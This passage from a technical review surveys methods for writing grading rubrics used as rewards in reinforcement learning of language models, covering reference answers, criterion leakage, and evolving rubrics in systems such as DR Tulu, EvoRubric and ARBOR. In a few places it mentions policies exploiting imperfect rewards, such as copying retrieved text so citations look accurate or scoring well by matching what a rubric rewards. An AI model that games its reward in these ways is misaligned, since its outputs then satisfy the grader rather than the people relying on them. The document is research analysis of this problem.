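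The method also depends on variety among the policy's answers. As training progresses, the eight answers become more alike, and merging them adds little to what each one already contains. The researchers found that the policy stops improving at that point. An outside reference doesn't have this limit, because its content doesn't depend on what the policy currently writes.

### Measuring what a reference adds

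Benchmark scores show whether a reference answer helped, but not what it added to the rubric. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, offer a simple way to measure what it added. They turn research papers into training tasks in which a model must write a research plan. The question comes from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. They keep the two apart because a criterion that only restates the question rewards the model for paraphrasing it.

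They call the problem criterion leakage. To measure it, they give a language model the question and the rubric, and ask for each criterion whether one could infer it directly from the question. The leakage rate is

$$L=\frac{\text{number of criteria inferable from the question alone}}{\text{total number of criteria}}$$

For their own training set, $L$ is 3.73%. It is 11.90% for HealthBench and reaches 34.10% for an earlier dataset of research goals.

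The leakage rate of one rubric doesn't show what the reference added, because a generator given only the prompt can also write criteria from its general knowledge. A better measure is the difference in leakage rate between two rubrics for the same prompt, one written with the reference and one without. Wang and colleagues don't report this difference, but the note to the upstairs neighbour can illustrate it. If the prompt-only rubric has criteria for a mention of the noise, a clear request, a civil tone and brevity, and the judge finds only the first two inferable from the instruction, $L$ is 2/4. If the reference-conditioned rubric has criteria for a clear request, an early start at work, quiet after ten and a phone number, only the request is inferable, so $L$ falls to 1/4.

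The reference has clearly added something, but a good note could leave out all three of the new criteria. A low leakage rate shows that a rubric contains information beyond the question, but not whether every good answer needs that information or it only reflects one writer's preferences. In the bicarbonate rubric, the warning about rapid correction and the figure of 150 mEq might both count as information that the question doesn't give.

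Wang and colleagues' own training results show that less leakage doesn't guarantee a better rubric. They compared criteria written from the question alone with criteria written from the question and the reference answer. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation, in which the policy learns to match the predictions of a copy of the model that sees the rubric. They scored the resulting plans for innovation and experimental design on two held-out benchmarks.

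| Criteria used in training | Innovation | Experimental design |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 13.19 | 10.24 |
| From the question and reference answer | 12.29 | 9.34 |
| Both sets, merged and ranked | 14.16 | 10.45 |

In this experiment, the reference made the rubric worse by 0.9 points on each benchmark, even though the benchmarks used the papers' methods and experiments as reference answers, which should have favoured the reference-conditioned criteria. The differences are small, though, and the rubrics served as extra context for the copy of the model, not as rewards, so the result may not carry over to GRPO.

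One explanation for the contrast with HealthBench is that good medical answers overlap more than good research plans do. Doctors answering the same emergency question will agree on most of the essential advice, but scientists with the same research goal may propose entirely different experiments. A rubric based on one plan will then include many criteria that another plan doesn't need to meet.

### When one expert's choice becomes a requirement

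*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that writes and refines rubrics. In one version, a language model compared a response with an expert's answer and listed the response's flaws. A second model call turned any flaw that the rubric didn't cover into a new criterion. The researchers found that these criteria tended to overfit to the expert's answer by requiring its details and choices of solution. A correct response could then lose points for differing from the expert's. They left this step out of the final system.

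They report this as an observation and don't count the affected criteria or measure the damage. But the procedure could easily cause it, because a model that looks for flaws by comparing a response with an answer it takes to be correct can treat any difference as a flaw. The note about noise that invites the neighbour for coffee lacks a phone number, so "leaves a phone number" becomes a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues instead ask their generator what a good response should contain, which is less risky, but the 150 mEq criterion shows that the same thing can happen there.

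In *When Rubrics Fail* (March 2026), Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues make a broader argument in their study of virtual try-on, in which a model takes a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment and produces an image of the person wearing it. Many different images can be correct, because the cloth can hang in many ways and the light can fall differently. They argue that if a rubric generator works from one correct image, its criteria will either be so generic that they fit every correct image and give little information about what makes one good, or so specific that they penalize other images that are equally good.

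A criterion can still be specific while accepting different good answers. "The note gives the neighbour a way to reply" is more specific than "the note is helpful", and both the phone number and the coffee invitation satisfy it. A good generator could produce that criterion by identifying the phone number's purpose. The objection is strongest where good answers have few purposes in common, or where the generator copies a detail without identifying its purpose.

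Human-written material also appears to bring rubrics closer to those of experts. Tkachenko and colleagues gave extra context to a rubric generator that another team had trained to work from prompts alone. They then measured the correlation between how its rubrics and expert-written rubrics ranked responses, where 1 means perfect agreement. On PRBench, a set of law and finance tasks, adding model responses and an expert's reasoning raised the correlation from 0.226 to 0.353. On HealthBench, adding model responses and a human-written answer raised it from 0.172 to 0.279. On two benchmarks with no human material, adding model responses alone raised the correlation on one and lowered it on the other. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two inputs, but the larger gains came where an expert had contributed.

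Tkachenko and colleagues found that the HealthBench answers that helped don't score highly on the benchmark's own rubrics, so they told the generator to treat the answers only as examples. This agrees with the result from merged answers, where mediocre text still yielded useful criteria.

None of these experiments directly measures how much rubrics written from reference answers penalize other valid answers. A direct test would use questions for which two experts gave good but different answers. A generator would write a rubric from one answer, and a judge would use it to score the other. If the second answer scored much lower than it did on a prompt-only rubric, the reference would have narrowed the criteria. HealthBench scores can't replace this test, because a policy can score well by always answering in the one way that the physicians' rubrics reward.

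### Telling the generator that other answers count

The simplest remedy is to put a warning in the generator's prompt. Tkachenko and colleagues describe the expert's answer there as one example of a good response and add that other correct responses should still pass. With this warning, a generator might write the criterion "gives a way to reply" instead of "leaves a phone number".

They don't report a comparison with and without the warning. In their experiments, they never gave the generator a dataset's answer as an expert reference, so they didn't test the sentence about other correct responses on one. A similar sentence covered the expert reasoning in PRBench. Gunjal and colleagues' prompt contains a weaker warning, that the reference is ideal but not necessarily exhaustive and should serve only as guidance. This implies that a response may include more than the reference, but not that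 it may make different choices. The generator wrote the 150 mEq criterion with this warning in its prompt.

### Checking criteria against strong and weak models

*Rubricon* also removes criteria after checking them against responses. For each prompt, the system collects five responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. It then calculates

$$e(c)=p_{\text{strong}}(c)-p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

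where $p_{\text{strong}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{weak}}(c)$ are the shares of verdicts on which each model's responses pass criterion $c$. It deletes the criterion if $e(c)$ is below −0.10, meaning that the weak model passes clearly more often. It also deletes criteria that a separate model considers too easy for an evasive or poor response to satisfy.

Removing a criterion can stop a rubric from penalizing a good answer. In one example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. An early version of the rubric penalized responses that stated a diagnosis with certainty, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost points for saying that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed by saying that it could be. Claude's response scored higher on the physicians' rubric. After the system removed this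 criterion and several others, the correlation between its ranking of eight responses and the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925.

But the check won't catch a narrow criterion if strong models usually make the same choice as the expert. Suppose four of the five strong notes leave a phone number and the fifth offers coffee, while one of the three weak notes leaves a number. Then $e(c)$ is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. This high score keeps the phone-number criterion in the rubric, although it penalizes the good note that offers coffee. The check can detect criteria that prefer worse models, but it uses averages, so one unusual good answer has little effect on the result.

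Removing criteria can also discard valid ones. In the peanut example, the system deleted a criterion against reassuring the user that the friend could safely stay at home, because it was rated too easy to satisfy. The researchers note that every sampled response passed three of the deleted criteria and argue that future responses are unlikely to fail them. But responses may start to fail them once training changes the policy, as could also happen with the civil tone of the noise note.

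The full system produces better rubrics by the measures its designers used. The deletion step raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408 in the first round, and a second round of additions and deletions raised it to 0.428. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the finished rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 73.9%, compared with 70.8% for rubrics from the best competing method. These results support the system as a whole, but they don't measure how it treats valid answers that differ from a reference.

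### Combining several sources

A generator could also draw on more than one answer or point of view. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, argue that a single model's rubric can be too narrow to recognize valid responses that present things differently. They have several models write candidate rubrics, then use another model call to merge them, remove repetition and resolve conflicts. They still show each model a response, because they find that rubrics written from the question alone drift towards generic or irrelevant criteria. A later step compares two strong responses and adds harder criteria.

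Merging criteria from different sources helps when the sources openly contradict each other. If one criterion requires 150 mEq and another requires 100, a model might replace both with "gives a partial dose and justifies it", which would accept either answer. But merging can make the rubric stricter when the sources simply make different choices. If one source contributes "leaves a phone number" and another contributes "invites the neighbour for coffee", both criteria may stay because they don't conflict, and a note would need to do both to get full marks.

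Li and colleagues rewrote the rubrics for the medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on each version. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones, a much larger difference than between using a reference and not using one. But the new rubrics came from newer models and included the harder criteria, and medical rubrics in the dataset average more than 30 criteria. The experiment shows that better rubrics were possible for the same questions, but not how much of the gain came from combining sources.

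*PaperGym* provides a more controlled case. Adding question-only criteria to reference-conditioned ones raised the innovation score from 12.29 to 14.16. The question-only criteria probably reduce the share of the rubric that depends on one paper's choices. But the system then ranks the merged criteria by their importance to the reference answer, which can push criteria based on those choices back to the top.

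### Counting errors instead

Ikezogwo and colleagues propose dropping the list of desired features. In their method, a judge looks at the generated image alongside the original photograph and the picture of the garment. It scores five aspects from 0 to 1: the fit of the garment, its colour and pattern, realism, lighting, and whether the person and background are unchanged. To set each score, the judge counts errors internally and gives serious ones more weight. The method does not penalize valid alternatives, such as an unusual but correct fold in the cloth, as long as the judge recognizes them as valid.

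The researchers trained an image model with this reward and with rubrics, and then counted the remaining errors, weighted by severity.

| Training reward | Garment laid flat | Garment worn by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Single overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Error counting did best, and rubrics did worse than a single overall score. For images of garments worn by a fashion model, training with rubrics left slightly more errors than the starting model had. A count of errors may favour a policy trained to avoid them, but error counting also won when the researchers evaluated the images with rubrics. A judge from a different model family ranked the three rewards in the same order on these images of worn garments, though it found fewer errors after training with rubrics than in the starting model.

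However, the rubric generator in this experiment had no reference image, so the results don't test the claim that a reference makes rubrics too specific. They do support the claim that rubrics can be too generic when many outputs are valid.

The version of the method that works also gives a score and a short summary, so a developer can't trace the reward to individual verdicts as they could with a rubric. When the judge had to list errors and the reward came from that list, training failed, with 6.03 errors for flat garments and 5.72 for worn ones. Near-identical images could get very different lists.

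Error counting may be harder to use for text. In virtual try-on, the picture of the garment shows the judge the correct colour and sleeve length. A request for a note about noise comes with no such standard. Rudeness is plainly an error, but a missing phone number is an error only if the recipient needs a way to reply. To count omissions, the judge must decide what a good answer has to contain, which the rubric was supposed to specify.

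## Rubrics rewritten during training from the model's own responses: DR Tulu

Most of the rubrics described so far stayed the same during training, so they couldn't adapt to faults that appeared only after the policy had started to change, such as the overviews that Viswanathan and colleagues had to rule out by hand. One alternative is to show the rubric generator the policy's latest responses throughout training and let it keep revising the rubric. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) does this for deep research, in which a model runs a series of searches and then writes a long report with citations.

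DR Tulu-8B is Qwen3-8B trained first to imitate about 16,000 research sessions by stronger models, and then with GRPO on about 9,000 questions. The GRPO stage raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 that OpenAI's Deep Research scored at the time. Revised rubrics were only part of the method, which also rewarded searching, citations and correct formatting.

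### How the rubric changes

For each question, the system works as follows:

1. Before training, it searches the web or academic papers using the question itself. A generator reads the results and writes an initial rubric. These criteria are persistent, meaning that they stay in use for the whole run.
2. Each time the question comes up in training, the policy produces eight rollouts. A rollout here includes the policy's searches and the text they returned, as well as the final answer.
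3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the eight rollouts and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word so that the citations look accurate.
4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the eight answers on the persistent and the evolving criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
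5. The system calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores on each evolving criterion. It deletes any criterion with a standard deviation of zero, and keeps the five highest of the rest.

About 4,000 of the questions came from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset. For these, the system skipped the first search and used the dataset's reference-conditioned rubrics as the persistent criteria.

The judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is a weighted share, as before, except that criteria describing faults have negative weights, so a response loses points for each fault it contains. The denominator includes only the positive weights.

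Step 5 deletes criteria on which every response gets the same score because they give GRPO no signal. The ranking also favors criteria that split the group more evenly. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a criterion that four of eight responses meet and 0.33 for one that a single response meets. The ranking doesn't account for how important a criterion is, and the generator's output format has no field for importance.

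The main run lasted 4,000 steps and went through the questions 14.5 times, so each question came up about once every 275 steps. A new criterion immediately affects the reward for the responses it was written from. If it is kept, it next scores responses from a policy that has had hundreds of further updates.

### Separating search results from responses

Unlike a prompt-only generator, the generator in step 3 receives the policy's responses and the text that the policy retrieved. Either could improve the rubric.

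Shao and colleagues first measured how specific the criteria were. They call a criterion assertive if it states what the response should contain, as in "The response should mention benchmarks A and B", and descriptive if it only names a topic, as in "The response should discuss benchmarks." They used GPT-4o with web search to classify the criteria and check the assertive ones for accuracy.

| Rubric | Share of criteria that are assertive | Factual accuracy of assertive criteria |
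|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 0 | – |
| Written from the question, without search | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Initial, written with search results | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Evolving, written from rollouts | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The whole increase in specificity comes from search. The initial rubrics are slightly more assertive than the evolving ones, even though their generator had seen no responses from the policy. The generator of the evolving rubrics also read the retrieved text, so their criteria do not show that responses alone make a rubric specific.

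Like the 150 mEq criterion, "mention benchmarks A and B" could penalize a good alternative. The accuracy score doesn't capture this because it only measures whether the facts in a criterion are true.

The researchers also trained policies on three kinds of fixed rubric for 500 steps, using only questions about scientific literature. Comparing these policies isolates the effect of the initial search, because none of the rubric generators was given a response.

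| Training rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| From the question alone | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| From the question and search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search results added 1.1 points to the average. Most of the gain came from HealthBench, where rubrics written from the question alone had made the policy worse. On ScholarQA, the benchmark closest to the training questions, search made almost no difference.

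In another comparison, one run used the initial search-based rubrics throughout and a second added evolving ones. Over 2,500 steps, the run without evolving rubrics fell behind by up to 2 points on average, and the gap widened as training went on. The researchers attribute this to new knowledge that the policy found as it explored. If so, part of the gain comes from further searching and is only weak evidence for the value of comparing responses.

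The two runs also differed in other ways. Adding criteria gave the judge more to assess. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the initial rubrics and the larger GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving ones, so some of the gain may come from using a better model to write them.

In another run, Qwen3-8B replaced both GPT models. Full rollouts didn't fit into its context, so the generator read only the final answers, not the search records. After 1,000 steps the policy averaged 58.3, against 59.6 for the main run at the same point and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The evolving rubrics therefore didn't depend on the full search records or on a strong generator. But there was no matching run without evolving criteria, and a report with citations already contains much of what the policy found.

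The experiments in *EvoRubric* show what responses add without search, since they cover medicine, writing and science rather than deep research, and the policy has no search tool. One baseline used fixed rubrics that a frozen Qwen3 model wrote from the prompt before training. In another, a frozen model of the same size kept adding criteria after reading the policy's current responses. Averaged over five benchmarks and three training runs each, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 52.90 with fixed rubrics and 53.19 with evolving ones, and a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 59.05 and 59.07.

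These differences are too small to count as an improvement, so with this generator, reading current responses gave almost no benefit over writing the rubric once from the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 39.53 to 42.25 when GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving criteria, so a stronger generator may make better use of responses. However, no run used fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1, which might also have beaten those from Qwen3.

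### A fault the initial rubric missed

The best evidence that responses can supply a useful criterion without search is a very small experiment. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without tools, on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of giving a language model retrieved documents to use. The initial rubric had one criterion, that the response mention the first paper to propose the technique.

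Some responses contained Python code instead of a literature survey. In the paper's example, the program loads a file of "survey data" and compares the answers in it, apparently because the model treated "survey" as meaning a questionnaire. In the run with evolving rubrics, the generator wrote negative criteria against the code in these responses. Responses with code then became less common than in the run that kept the single initial criterion.

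A generator that sees only an instruction to write a survey would be unlikely to forbid code by name, because nothing in the instruction suggests that a model might produce a program. It could still have included a criterion requiring a survey in prose, which the program would have failed. The researchers deliberately chose a very thin initial rubric, which made the evolving criteria look more necessary than they would beside a normal one. The experiment shows that a generator can find and discourage an unexpected fault by reading responses, but it used only one prompt, so it can't show how often that matters.

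### ARBOR: gold answers against search trajectories

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria written from a reference answer with criteria written from the policy's own attempts. The policy answers factual questions that require several searches. Each question has a short correct answer, called the gold answer, and the main reward is the word overlap between the policy's answer and the gold answer. The rubric adds a smaller reward.

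In one version of this ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system), the generator reads the question and the gold answer and writes 5 to 10 criteria before seeing any attempt. In another, it compares trajectories, which are complete records of the policy's reasoning, searches and answer. It receives the trajectory with the most accurate answer, the one with the least accurate answer and the best of the rest, and identifies what the policy did differently. The system grades that group of trajectories with the resulting criteria, then discards the criteria.

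The full ARBOR system instead collects criteria from many questions, merges them into general ones and reuses them. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Additional reward | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Criteria from question and gold answer | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Criteria from trajectories, used once | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
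| Criteria from trajectories, merged and reused | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

Criteria written from trajectories beat criteria written from gold answers by 1.7, 1.6 and 3.4 points. But for the largest model, both did worse than no rubric, so using trajectories mainly reduced the harm from the rubric. The two smaller differences are uncertain because the benchmarks have only 125 to 200 test questions each.

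The two versions also reward different things. In the second version, the generator must write criteria about the process, such as how the policy worded its queries or when it stopped searching, and not about the content of the answer. A generator given only a question and its short answer can write criteria for little except the outcome, which the main reward already measures. The advantage of trajectories may therefore come from grading the process. A fairer test would ask for process criteria in both versions.

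The second version also uses the gold answer. The system uses it to decide which trajectories count as good and bad, and can show it to the generator. So the experiment compares a gold answer alone with a gold answer plus trajectories. The judging also differs, because the first version uses one overall rating from 1 to 10 and ARBOR's method uses pairwise comparisons.

When every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, the system can't contrast a right answer with a wrong one, so it writes no criteria. This happened in 38 to 44% of groups during training of the full system. The full system can still grade those groups with reused criteria, which may explain much of its lead over the version that uses criteria only once. Another possible reason is that merging criteria removes details that mattered only for one question. For example, three criteria about looking up particular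 people or works became one about identifying the right entity before searching for facts about it.

ARBOR also rejects a new criterion if responses that score well on it tend to have less accurate answers. Open-ended tasks rarely allow this check. A report on a research topic has no gold answer to compare against, so DR Tulu can test whether a criterion separates responses but not whether it favours the better ones.

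### Where narrowing can enter

DR Tulu favours criteria that distinguish between responses, both when the generator writes criteria and when the system chooses which to delete. The generator is prompted to write only criteria that distinguish the responses it is shown. The rubric-update prompt in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* repeats DR Tulu's almost word for word, including the instruction to exclude criteria that apply equally to all responses. ARBOR's prompt likewise rules out a criterion if both trajectories in a comparison show the same search behaviour.

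This instruction prevents the generator from adding a requirement that every response already meets or that every response misses. The omission matters only if the persistent criteria don't already include that requirement. Suppose the initial rubric for the note to the upstairs neighbour requires a civil tone. The first drafts differ only in whether they name a time, so the generator adds a criterion for naming one. A hostile draft will still lose points whenever one appears, because the civility criterion is persistent. But if every draft lacks a way to reply, none will lose points for it, because neither set of criteria requires one.

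The generator can add a missing criterion later. If one of the eight drafts happens to include a phone number, the generator can add "leaves a way to reply", which rewards that draft immediately. But because only one draft in eight meets the criterion, its standard deviation is only 0.33. If five other criteria split the drafts more evenly, the system deletes it after that single update. The same can happen to a negative criterion for a rare but serious fault.

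Another weakness of negative criteria is that the system deletes them once the policy stops committing the fault, because every response then gets the same score. In the survey example, a rule against code would disappear as soon as no response contained any. If code came back, the generator would have to detect it again, and for most questions it couldn't do so for hundreds of steps.

The Tri-Evolution system also keeps persistent criteria, but for many tasks these come from earlier responses. After the first step, a second model, called the proposer, writes half the tasks in each batch. To guide it, the judge summarizes the policy's recent strengths and weaknesses as four to six "meta rubrics", which also serve as the persistent criteria for the new tasks. Since the judge writes them before the tasks exist, they can't contain anything specific to a task. They also favor criteria on which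 responses differ, because the judge is told to identify qualities that separate strong from weak performance.

The proposer's reward also encourages it to stay close to what the policy can already do. The reward is higher when the policy does badly on a meta rubric, but only if at least one response meets it. This condition removes the incentive to write tasks around a requirement that the policy never meets, including impossible tasks, which would teach the policy nothing.

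Revising the rubrics seemed to help this system. The researchers trained one version without the revisions, in a mode where the policy can't search. The full system started slightly behind this version but overtook it, and was still improving when the other had nearly levelled off. This suggests that the benefit of reading responses doesn't depend on search results, although the training tasks also change as the policy improves.

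### Fixed criteria beside evolving ones

DR Tulu and *EvoRubric* both keep a fixed rubric beside the evolving one, but they combine the two differently. In EvoRubric, a frozen copy of the starting model writes 2 to 8 base criteria for each prompt before training. These are prompt-only criteria, and they never change. During training, the policy itself reads eight of its own responses and proposes new criteria, and a separate pool keeps up to ten of them. The reward for a response $o$ is

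$$R(o)=S_{\text{base}}(o)+S_{\text{pool}}(o)-p_{\text{len}}(o)$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ and $S_{\text{pool}}$ are the scores on the base and evolving criteria, each between −1 and 1, and $p_{\text{len}}$ is a penalty for very long responses.

Scoring the two sets separately stops a growing pool from reducing the weight of the base criteria. Suppose there are five base criteria and ten evolving ones, all positive and equally weighted. Under a single weighted average, a response that fails one base criterion loses 1/15 of the total. Under EvoRubric's formula, it loses 1/5 of the base score, however many criteria are in the pool.

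DR Tulu and EvoRubric also differ in when they delete a criterion. DR Tulu deletes one when every response meets it or every response fails it. EvoRubric removes an evolving criterion when every response meets it or, if it describes a fault, when every response avoids that fault. A positive criterion that every response fails has no effect on the current reward, but it can stay in EvoRubric's pool until a later response meets it. It may still be removed before then, because the pool drops its oldest entries when it is full. The next section covers another option, which is to keep a criterion but change its weight.

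In one example, a patient asks how to store insulin. The base criteria cover refrigeration, a general limit of 28 days at room temperature, freezing, overheating, and sunlight. One response mentions that a particular long-acting insulin lasts up to 56 days and that cloudy insulin needs rolling, not shaking. Another discusses insulin pens. The evolving criteria then add storage times by type of insulin, advice against shaking, rules for pens, and a suggestion to check the package insert or ask a pharmacist.

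These additions are useful, and a generator might not have thought of them from the question alone. But the patient didn't mention a pen or cloudy insulin, so a short answer that covered the basics would now lose points for leaving them out. The patient might also want to know how to recognize insulin that has gone bad, which neither set of criteria requires.

Looking for differences can also produce criteria that are wrong. EvoRubric uses another frozen copy of the starting model to filter out criteria that are false, redundant, trivial or unrelated to quality. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics reviewed the pools for 20 medical prompts after each of four passes through the training data. With this filter, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% to 5.1%. Without it, the share rose from 12.1% to 39.1%, and the invalid criteria included some that rewarded length or an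 arbitrary format.

The rise during training might come from the policy improving. Its responses then probably differ less in ways that matter, so a generator that must find differences picks trivial ones. The audit doesn't test this explanation. The invalid criteria did harm the policy. Without the check, it scored 47.81 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, compared with 49.25 before any training and 53.75 with the full system.

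The full system averaged 56.28 across the five benchmarks with the 8-billion-parameter policy, about 3 points more than either fixed rubrics or evolving rubrics from a frozen generator. It also trains the policy to write better criteria, partly by rewarding criteria that distinguish between the current responses. Removing that reward lowered the HealthBench score from 45.13 to 38.92, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. So rewarding criteria that distinguish between responses can be very useful in a system that also checks criteria for validity and keeps a fixed rubric.

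Evolving criteria also made the source of the base rubric less important. With fixed rubrics, expert-written criteria gave a HealthBench score of 41.83 and model-written ones gave 38.89. Adding evolving criteria raised the scores to 44.64 and 45.13, respectively. The policy's responses may have revealed some of what the experts would have contributed.

### Whether the rubrics lost valid criteria

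None of these four papers measured how many of the criteria an expert would want were missing from the rubrics or disappeared during training. Benchmark scores give only indirect evidence. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, so training with a rubric that lost many important ones should eventually lower the score, but the average can rise while the policy gets worse at a few rare requirements.

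The audit in *EvoRubric* comes closest. In each pool, annotators counted the valid, distinct qualities that the base rubric didn't cover, then divided by the number of criteria in the pool. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, this share fell from 89.19% after the first pass to 75.16% after the fourth. The pools also shrank, from 185 criteria to 157, so the number of distinct qualities fell from 165 to 118, or from about eight per prompt to six. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the number fell from 153 to 106.

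Some of this decline is intentional, because the system removes criteria the policy has learned to meet. The count doesn't show which criteria were removed for that reason and which were displaced by newer or invalid ones. It also can't include a requirement the generator never wrote.

Annotators also compared final responses to 50 medical prompts. Overall, they preferred EvoRubric's policy to the one trained with GPT-4.1's evolving criteria, by 48% to 38%, with the rest tied. But they preferred the second policy for completeness, by 46% to 36%. Both policies were trained on evolving criteria, so this doesn't show that such criteria make answers less complete than fixed ones do.

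This would be fairly easy to measure directly on HealthBench. Researchers could save the rubric at several points in training and count how many of the physicians' criteria it contained each time. They could then check whether the policy still met the criteria that had been deleted.

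## Criteria that current responses do not yet meet

Nothing leads DR Tulu's generator to add a requirement that all of the policy's current responses miss. Researchers have tried to overcome this limit by showing the generator better responses than the policy can write, by keeping every criterion and changing only the weights, and by teaching the policy to meet criteria it almost never meets on its own.

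### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, showed the generator better responses. Their reason comes from a calculation about imperfect rewards. Suppose training maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is then

$$\pi_r(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

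so a small $\beta$ concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses.

Now suppose that the true quality of the reference model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a function $f$ turn true quality into the reward that training uses. Zhang and colleagues assume that $f$ may reorder the responses but leaves the rewards evenly spread. After training, the policy's average true quality is a weighted average over all reward levels,

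$$\int_0^1 \omega(u)\,q(u)\,du,\qquad \omega(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the responses that receive reward $u$, and $\omega(u)$ is the weight on that level. The exponential makes high rewards count for much more. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of rewards carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%.

If the reward ranks the best fifth of responses in reverse order, a policy trained with a very small $\beta$ ends up at the 80th percentile of true quality, because responses at that percentile get the highest reward. Reversing the worst fifth instead would barely lower the policy's quality.

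But rubric scores often tie, which breaks the assumption that rewards are evenly spread. The calculation also concerns the best responses that the reference model can already produce, so it doesn't show that a generator needs examples from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues use stronger models because a weak policy produces its best responses so rarely that collecting them would take too many samples.

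### Refining a rubric with strong answers

GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. Its instructions suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria, so even this version is meant to ask for more than a typical response contains. The system then refines it:

1. Stronger models answer the prompt.
2. The system scores their answers with the current rubric and picks the two highest scorers.
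3. GPT-4.1 compares the two and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria so that the rubric can tell them apart.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new rubric.

One example prompt is a question about the likely diagnosis for a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identify an infected blood clot behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. Only one of them mentions urgent imaging, so GPT-4.1 adds a criterion for it. After this and other changes, the answers score 25 and 22 out of 27.

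Imaging is sensible advice, but the prompt asked only for a diagnosis. A short, correct answer would now lose points.

Neither answer included a disclaimer or advice to seek care. The initial rubric already had a criterion for this, and it remained after the refinement. If it had been missing, comparing these two answers would probably not have revealed the omission, because they don't differ on that point.

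### How the quality of the answers affects the rubric

Zhang and colleagues varied the answers that GPT-4.1 compared. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more diverse pool from 16 leading models. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

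| Rubric | General, wins (%) | Health, wins (%) | Finance, wins (%) | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 29.1 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 31.6 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 33.5 |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 35.1 |

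One good pair of responses helped only a little, and the HealthBench score went down. Replacing it with a great pair added 3 to 4 points to each win rate. Using four great pairs added another 2 to 7 points, and diversity added 1 to 3 more. So showing responses to the generator is not enough to improve the rubric much, because the quality of the responses and the number of comparisons also matter.

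GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, which probably favoured policies trained on its own criteria. The researchers deliberately used one model for both so that disagreement between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the answers. HealthBench's physician-written criteria provide a more independent check, where the best rubrics gained 5 points over prompt-only ones.

The policy can also learn directly from the strong answers. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro gave win rates of 35.9% on general prompts and 25.8% on health, higher than with prompt-only rubrics and slightly lower than with rubrics refined with one great pair. On finance, the win rate from imitation was only 26.0%.

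Refining rubrics with better answers made them more accurate at comparing high-quality responses. On pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, prompt-only rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for rubrics refined with four great pairs. Both figures are below 50% because ties count as errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer ties, since even a criterion unrelated to quality would break some ties the right way. Rubrics refined with diverse pairs reached 47.9%, slightly lower than those refined with less diverse pairs, so this measure doesn't explain why diversity helped in training.

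In extended training runs on health and finance, policies trained on prompt-only rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four great and diverse pairs declined much later.

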